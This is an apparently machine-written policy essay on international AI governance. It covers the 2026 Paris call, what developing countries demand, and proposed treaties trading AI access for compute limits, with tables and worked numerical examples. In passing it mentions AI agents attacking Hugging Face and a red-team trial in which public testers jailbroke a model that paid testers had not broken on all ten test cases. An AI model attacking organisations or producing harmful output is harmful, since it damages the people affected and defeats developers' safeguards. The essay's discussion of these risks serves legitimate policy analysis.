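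Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also recommended open-source tools to the Security Council as a way to spread control beyond a few companies and countries. But as with any shared weights, the supplier can't take these tools back after misuse.

### The Paris call

On 9 November, Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and faster sharing of warnings.

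The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four research and civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta were also absent, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

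| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris call, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 20 | 9 |
| Low- and middle-income countries | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | Sierra Leone |
| AI companies | None | 9 |
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Strict standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a system crosses one | None |
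| International body | Explore an institution to set standards and enable verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Help for other regions | Expertise and trusted evaluation | More accessible methods and results, and a public repository |

Macron won over Britain, Japan and the companies that governments had only made demands of in September. He also got developers to promise ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. That promise covers the stage at which the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the declaration dropped the capability thresholds, and most of the developing countries were no longer involved. Stanciuc reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

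In one passage, policymakers recognised that laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This could matter a great deal to countries that bear risks created elsewhere. In the 2015 climate talks, rich countries ruled out any basis for liability. Suppose an AI agent run by a foreign company shuts down Kenya's power grid at a cost of $500 million. If the law made the company pay, Kenya would recover its losses, and the company would have had a reason to spend more on safety beforehand.

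But the passage also mentions legal certainty for AI companies, which could lead to a cap on the damages they owe. Argentina was already offering them limited liability. And no court could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so liability can help only with disasters that leave a solvent company and a working legal system.

### Sorting the demands

The table sorts the September speeches by what each government asked for. This required some judgement, because few speakers put their demands in these terms.

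| Government | Access | Money | A voice in the rules | Freedom from limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | | | | Yes |
| Bangladesh | Yes | | | |
| Barbados | | | Yes | |
| Brazil | | | Yes | |
| DR Congo | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| India | | | | Yes |
| Nigeria | | | | Yes |
| Pakistan | Yes | | Yes | For latecomers |
| South Africa | | | Yes | |
| Türkiye | | | Yes | |
| United States | | | | Yes |

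Türkiye is on the list because President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan asked for a UN convention on AI, which all members could negotiate. Brazil is on it because Lula objected to companies bypassing the UN.

Most of these demands are compatible with a limit on frontier AI. A government can get cheaper models for its clinics or a seat on a standards committee while the leading companies slow down. India's demand is the hardest to reconcile with a limit, because it concerns the right to build models. A limit might still satisfy India if it applied to every country and was set well above what Indian companies plan to build. Milei's objection to regulation leaves less room for compromise.

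Money was much less prominent than in the climate talks, and DR Congo was the only one of these governments to endorse a fund. But nobody had yet asked developing countries to give anything up. In the ozone talks, India and China demanded payment when joining the treaty would have meant giving up cheap chemicals. If a proposed AI limit threatened a country's own plans, its government would probably demand payment too.

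Giving developing countries a voice in the rules can slow an agreement down, though it may look like an easy concession for rich countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants developing countries to have an equal voice on AI, as on climate change. If that meant consensus among all 193 UN members, either Argentina or the United States could block a limit alone. Voting by groups, as on the ozone fund's committee, would avoid that.

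Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to negotiate global principles and standards during his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes Brazil, India, South Africa and the African Union, so talks there would give many developing countries some influence, though Barbados and Bangladesh would have no seat of their own.

### Do poorer states accept more risk?

Jones's model predicts that a poor country will accept more risk than a rich one if both gain equally from AI. The list of countries that signed the Call seems to support this, because 15 of the 20 have high incomes. About a quarter of the UN's high-income members signed, compared with only about 4 percent of its other members.

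However, Norway and Finland gathered the signatures quickly, and Støre had been phoning colleagues abroad. Six of the fifteen rich signatories are Nordic or Baltic countries, so the list probably reflects existing diplomatic ties as well as attitudes to risk.

Countries with similar incomes also took opposite sides. Kenya and Nigeria would have similar cutoffs in the model, yet Kenya's president signed the Call and Nigeria's government complained of paranoia. Norway launched the appeal, while the United States, also very rich, rejected international control altogether. The American position is especially hard to reconcile with the simple prediction, since Americans have more to lose than almost anyone else.

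Unequal gains could explain part of this. A co-chair told a United Nations meeting that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in all other countries combined. The United States also had about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters. If most of the income from AI goes to the countries that build it, the United States has high stakes despite its wealth, and Kenya may have lower stakes than its poverty suggests. In the earlier example, a poor country that received only a third of the growth became more cautious than the rich one.

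Having AI developers doesn't predict every country's position, either. Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates all have companies or institutes that build large models, and each signed at least one of the two appeals. Argentina has no comparable industry but opposed regulation, perhaps because Milei hopes to attract one.

Differences in belief make the comparison even harder. Trump has called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", and a president who thinks the danger is close to zero will oppose limits regardless of his country's income. Neither the Call nor the Paris declaration gives a probability of catastrophe or a maximum its signatories would accept, so it is impossible to tell from the signatures how much risk any of them would tolerate.

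Most of them also gave up little by signing. Kenya has no frontier company, and American and Chinese developers would bear most of the cost of mandatory testing. The small island states were in a similar position when they asked for a 1.5°C limit on warming. A more revealing test would be whether Kenya would refuse a powerful new model that its hospitals wanted if the developer had not allowed independent testing.

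## Proposals to trade access to AI for limits on its development

At the United Nations in September 2026, governments asked for access to AI and for limits on it, but almost none made one conditional on the other. Several researchers have drafted agreements that would link the two. Most of these drafts borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for not acquiring nuclear weapons, but they differ on how much access to offer and how severely to punish countries that break the rules.

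### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three motives for sharing AI's benefits across borders. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves, so that they don't depend on foreign suppliers. Governments with frontier companies may want allies, customers or support for common safety rules.

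A government looking for customers for its AI companies will subsidise subscriptions to their models, while a country that wants independence would rather have chips and engineers.

| What is shared | Examples | Attraction | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, cloud computing, data, training for engineers | The country can build its own systems | Someone may build dangerous ones |
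| Access to finished systems | Cheaper subscriptions, open models | Useful at once, without research costs | Needs electricity and internet access |
| Money | A share of profits or taxes, company shares | The country decides what to buy | Shareholders and voters may refuse |

Access to finished systems can be expensive for the people who need it most. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. AI companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. A discount also wouldn't help people who are offline, and in 2023 only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa used the internet.

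Money is more flexible. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. They would do so before they became that profitable, when the promise would cost them little. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company promises 10 percent of its annual profits above 1 percent of that, or $1 trillion. If the company made $1.5 trillion in a year, it would give away $50 billion, about $9 for each of the roughly 5.5 billion people in developing countries outside China. The poor country in the growth model needed at least $80 a person to leave the AI off, but a country with no frontier programme gives up much less and might accept $9.

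Actual offers have been far smaller. In 2024 an American-led partnership pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries, about two cents for each person living there.

### Four proposed agreements

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes access to advanced chips as a reward for enforcing safety standards on frontier AI. An international agency would set the standards and check whether each country enforced them. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would sell large quantities only to countries that passed. Losing access would hurt a country quickly, because chips improve too fast for stockpiling to be useful. A country that failed could buy again once it had corrected the problem. Countries would still have to pay for the chips, which poor countries might not be able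 to afford. The agency could also help countries with skills and computing infrastructure.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, and think that AI far more capable than humans would plausibly cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. Their draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². It also restricts research into better training methods and faster AI chips, because these would let developers build dangerous systems with less computation. People could keep using existing models.

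The United States and China would run this agreement together, and each could veto decisions. They would offer other countries security and supervised access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and could impose sanctions on those that refused.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting frontier development continue under supervision. Above a computing threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. In the earlier proposals the paper reviews, regulation would start at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

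Access matters most in Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. It follows the example of bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed common standards for banks whose collapse could endanger the whole financial system and left the rest to national regulators. For AI, Stauffacher proposes three layers:

- Binding rules would cover loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones.
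- Governments and companies would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports.
- Each country would decide everything else for itself.

Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules unless the same deal gives them access to AI. He thinks developing countries received less nuclear technology than they were promised, and that this access must therefore be "real, funded, and early".

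The three proposals that offer something in return for restraint compare as follows:

| | Chip agreement | Superintelligence agreement | Three-layer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Permission to buy advanced chips | Security and supervised use of AI chips | Help adapting open models, and shared regional computing |
| Recipients | Countries that pass the agency's checks | All members | Mainly developing countries |
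| In return for | Safety rules, monitoring and chip tracking | A ban on large training runs and some research | Binding rules on extreme risks |
| Who pays | Buyers pay for their chips | No donor named | Development banks and aid agencies |
| On breach | No new chips until the country complies | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, force | No penalty in the recommendations |

The limits differ enough to change what a developing country would give up. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A country that trained its own equivalent would use about four times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, but only one twenty-fifth of the lowest limit in Stauffacher's range. The stricter agreement would therefore have to offer India considerably more. Kenya might accept either agreement in return for similar benefits, since it has no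 frontier programme and could still adapt existing models to local languages.

### When to loosen the limits

A government that expects large benefits from AI will want to know when a limit on its development would end. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed limit, possibly for decades, until researchers had years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and had agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

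Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares conditions for raising a limit on training computation. His ratings for four of them are:

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments in control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI accidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
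| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the limit ended on a fixed date, it would end regardless of the danger, and companies could spend the last few months preparing for a surge in training. A period without accidents may show only that the restricted systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

Progress on safety is the best guide to when a treaty should loosen its limits, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. A treaty could require that a capable model withstand determined attackers. In a trial that Finke describes, well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would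 have loosened its limits too early.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. Limits would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted the conditions for loosening them. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

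Finke briefly notes that an accurate test is worth more to a state that expects to gain more from AI. The following invented example shows why. Suppose frontier development will probably be safe in five years. It would then be worth 10 a year to a poorer country and 1 a year to a richer one, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The table gives each country's expected loss under three tests, compared with lifting the limit safely after five years.

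| Test | Cost to poorer country | Cost to richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: lifts the limit after ten years, with no risk | 50 | 5 |
| Hasty: lifts it after five years, with a 10% chance of catastrophe | 10 | 10 |
| Accurate: lifts it after five years, with a 1% chance of catastrophe | 1 | 1 |

If only the cautious and hasty tests exist, the richer country wants the cautious one and the poorer country wants the hasty one. The accurate test would settle the dispute, saving the poorer country 9 compared with its next best option but the richer one only 4. Finke avoids this disagreement by assuming that the members (the NATO countries and China) expect similar economic benefits. In a wider agreement, poorer countries would have good reason to ask to help design the tests.

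### What countries without frontier AI can bargain with

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries in the Global South, such as India, Singapore and Brazil, could play more than a marginal role in preventing an AI catastrophe. Some could host the supercomputers or data centres needed for frontier training. Some have many of the workers who rate models' answers during training, or engineers who could make open models more dangerous by modifying them. Governments can regulate all of these activities. Developing countries have also influenced international rules before, for example by arguing that public health should come before intellectual property.

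Investment in data centres has grown enormously since 2023, so a country with land, electricity and a friendly government has more to offer. But hosting them also brings danger. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

Workers who rate AI answers may have lost some influence, because developers increasingly train models on material from other AI systems. Open models, including several of China's leading ones, have become more important. A government's cooperation is more valuable if its engineers can modify these models, though no government would want to advertise its citizens' ability to do harm.

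Minerals give leverage only to the few countries that have them. More countries can use access to their markets as leverage, but small countries need to do so together. Suppose a testing rule would cost an AI company $50 million a year, and the company earns $10 million a year in each of ten countries. If only one country adopted the rule, the company would leave. If all ten adopted the same rule, leaving would cost the company $100 million a year, so it would comply. A regional body such as the African Union could coordinate this.

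The proposals differ in how much developing countries' votes would count. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect when the United States and China agree, and other members can only recommend changes. Stauffacher proposes negotiating at the United Nations, where developing countries have a majority, and having the UN's scientific panel review the threshold. He cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

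Those countries can also make an agreement look more legitimate by joining it. The leading powers might manage without their approval, but would find it harder to stop chip smuggling without help from their customs officers.

Abungu and colleagues also ask what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. Nigeria's complaint at the UN about "paranoia" suggests that some governments are close to that view. Developing countries that adopted it could use the same influence to weaken limits.

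### Will the leaders keep sharing?

Once a country has given up its own frontier AI programme, the countries leading in AI could stop sharing access with it. No international court can easily force a powerful government to keep such a promise, and donors often miss their aid targets. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid goal of 0.7 percent of national income.

The longer a country leaves its AI programme idle, the weaker its bargaining position becomes. Suppose the programme is worth 20 when the country signs, but only 5 after five idle years, because its engineers have left and its chips are out of date. To get the country to sign, the leading countries have to promise benefits worth at least 20. Five years later, they could cut the remaining benefits to little more than 5, and the country would still do better by staying in the agreement. It should therefore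 insist on receiving benefits worth about 15 by then.

Companies could make their promises legally binding before they earn the profits, as supporters of the Windfall Clause suggest. They may abandon voluntary promises once they succeed. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon the cap to attract more investment.

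An international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, which would grow if AI became very profitable. Owning shares would be more secure than relying on a promise of payment. A government could still freeze the shares or tax the dividends heavily, but it would have to act openly instead of quietly failing to pay.

Computer hardware could also serve as collateral. To discourage countries from leaving the agreement they propose, Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, and licences that several countries would have to renew. They also mention placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Governments could use the same methods to enforce promises to share access to AI. For example, if a leading country kept some of its chips in Kenya and then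 broke its promises, Kenya could keep them. But chips lose value quickly, and the owner might retaliate.

### Shared danger and dependence

Sharing AI can spread the danger that an agreement is meant to contain, since nobody can recall an open model. It can also start a race. Dennis and colleagues cite a model of competition in which the leader's technology brings a lagging country close enough to compete, so it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided.

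The best reply is that countries can choose what to share. Medical software, internet connections and access to AI through a company's own servers give little direct help to someone training a frontier system. Belfield suggests that manufacturers could limit how some chips connect to each other and sell those chips more widely. Buyers could run models on them but could not easily join them into a large training cluster.

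These safeguards make it easier for suppliers to withdraw access, which recipients fear. Negotiators could ease this conflict by making the money hard to take back while keeping the most dangerous capabilities under control. An independent body, rather than the supplier, would then decide whether to cut off access.

Even a reliable supplier can leave a country dependent. Once hospitals and tax offices have reorganised their work around a foreign model, its supplier can demand political favours or higher prices. A contract might also require a country to use one company's cloud service or forbid it from developing a competing model.

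Stauffacher would reduce this dependence with open models and regional computing centres. Switzerland has published the weights, data and training methods of its Apertus model, which shows that a small but very rich country can produce an open model for others to use. A poorer country could use stronger foreign models for everyday work and keep an open model ready, so that its services would continue at lower quality if the supplier cut it off.

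### Payment or pressure

The United States and China might find it easier to threaten other countries than to pay them. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, countries that don't join may not own AI chips that could be used to build superintelligence. If any country appears to be building superintelligence, members may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Other members agree not to retaliate. At first, only the United States and China sit on the council that reviews whether an attack was justified.

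Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including people in the country that built it. Their draft allows force only when it is necessary and proportionate, prohibits using it for regime change or annexation, and requires it to end when the threat does. Most poor countries would also lose little from a ban on something they had no plans to build. If the chance of extinction is as high as the 10 percent the researchers use in their argument, a small country may well be safer under a harsh agreement than under none. But many governments don't believe that figure. Even if it is right, it supports compulsory limits but not denying other countries a vote or a share of the benefits.

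Pressure also creates practical problems. Under the draft, inspectors must get into a suspicious site within 24 hours, and they rely partly on tips from local people. A resentful government could delay the inspectors and frighten the informants. A large country such as India would be especially hard to coerce.

Frontier states can also disguise pressure as generosity. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction for countries that sign. Even an offer made in good faith can be worth less than it seems when prices are falling. If a school in Ghana could buy an AI tutor next year for a few dollars, a promise to provide one then is worth very little. Negotiators should therefore compare an offer with what the country would have received without an agreement or new restrictions.

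### An illustrative package

The package below is an illustration that combines several of these ideas. None of the researchers or governments above has proposed it, and its numbers are invented. In this example, a rich country has frontier AI companies, and a poor country of 50 million people plans to train a frontier system. Giving up that plan would cost the poor country $1 billion a year and be worth $2 billion a year to the rich one.

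| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shared capability threshold | Once a system can break into a power grid without human help, neither country may train it further or use it until independent auditors approve its safeguards. This includes existing systems. |
| Conditional access | The poor country gets models below the threshold at prices that reflect local incomes, and an open model that it can keep. |
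| Staged payment | The rich country pays $600 million a year in quarterly instalments. It also deposits $2 billion with a neutral trustee, who returns the money with interest if it keeps its promises. |
| Vote on revision | Both countries must approve any change to the threshold, though a joint technical body can tighten it for up to six months. |
| Review date | The limits expire after five years unless both countries extend them, once, for up to two years. |

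Suppose the access is worth $700 million a year more to the poor country than what it could get without the deal, and costs the rich country $200 million to provide. The poor country then receives $1.3 billion a year for giving up $1 billion. The rich country spends $800 million for restraint it values at $2 billion.

The benefits have to be conditional, since the growth model suggests that unconditional access would make the poor country more willing to gamble. If the auditors find that the country has broken the limit, it loses the instalments and all the access except services for hospitals and schools, which are worth $200 million a year. It would lose $1.1 billion a year to save $1 billion, but a government that expected $1.2 billion from its own programme would leave. Cutting off the hospitals too would strengthen the penalty, but patients would suffer for their government's decision.

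If the rich country stops paying or cuts off access without the auditors' approval, the trustee gives the rich country's deposit to the poor country over two years. This covers the full cost of the poor country's continued restraint while the two governments try to settle the dispute. The rich country would save $1.6 billion over that period but lose $2 billion. After two years, the poor country could restart its programme.

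The joint technical body would draft conditions for loosening the limits by the end of the third year and test them on existing systems over the next two years. During an extension, the instalments would rise to $900 million a year, so the rich country would have to pay to delay the decision. Automatic expiry protects the poor country from a permanent ban that it never accepted, but it could also end the limits while the danger remained. A more cautious government would want the limits to continue until both sides agreed to lift them, but it would probably have to pay more for that.

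Most poor countries have no frontier programme to give up, so they could not ask for $1 billion a year. They could still agree to register large data centres, report smuggled chips and admit inspectors, in return for smaller payments and the same access to AI.

The package would do less to restrain the rich country. A $2 billion deposit is trivial compared with what the leading AI companies spend on infrastructure. If one of the rich country's companies crossed the threshold, the poor country might learn of it from the auditors, but it could not impose a penalty large enough to matter. Restraining the rich country would require strict domestic laws or a matching agreement with another frontier power.
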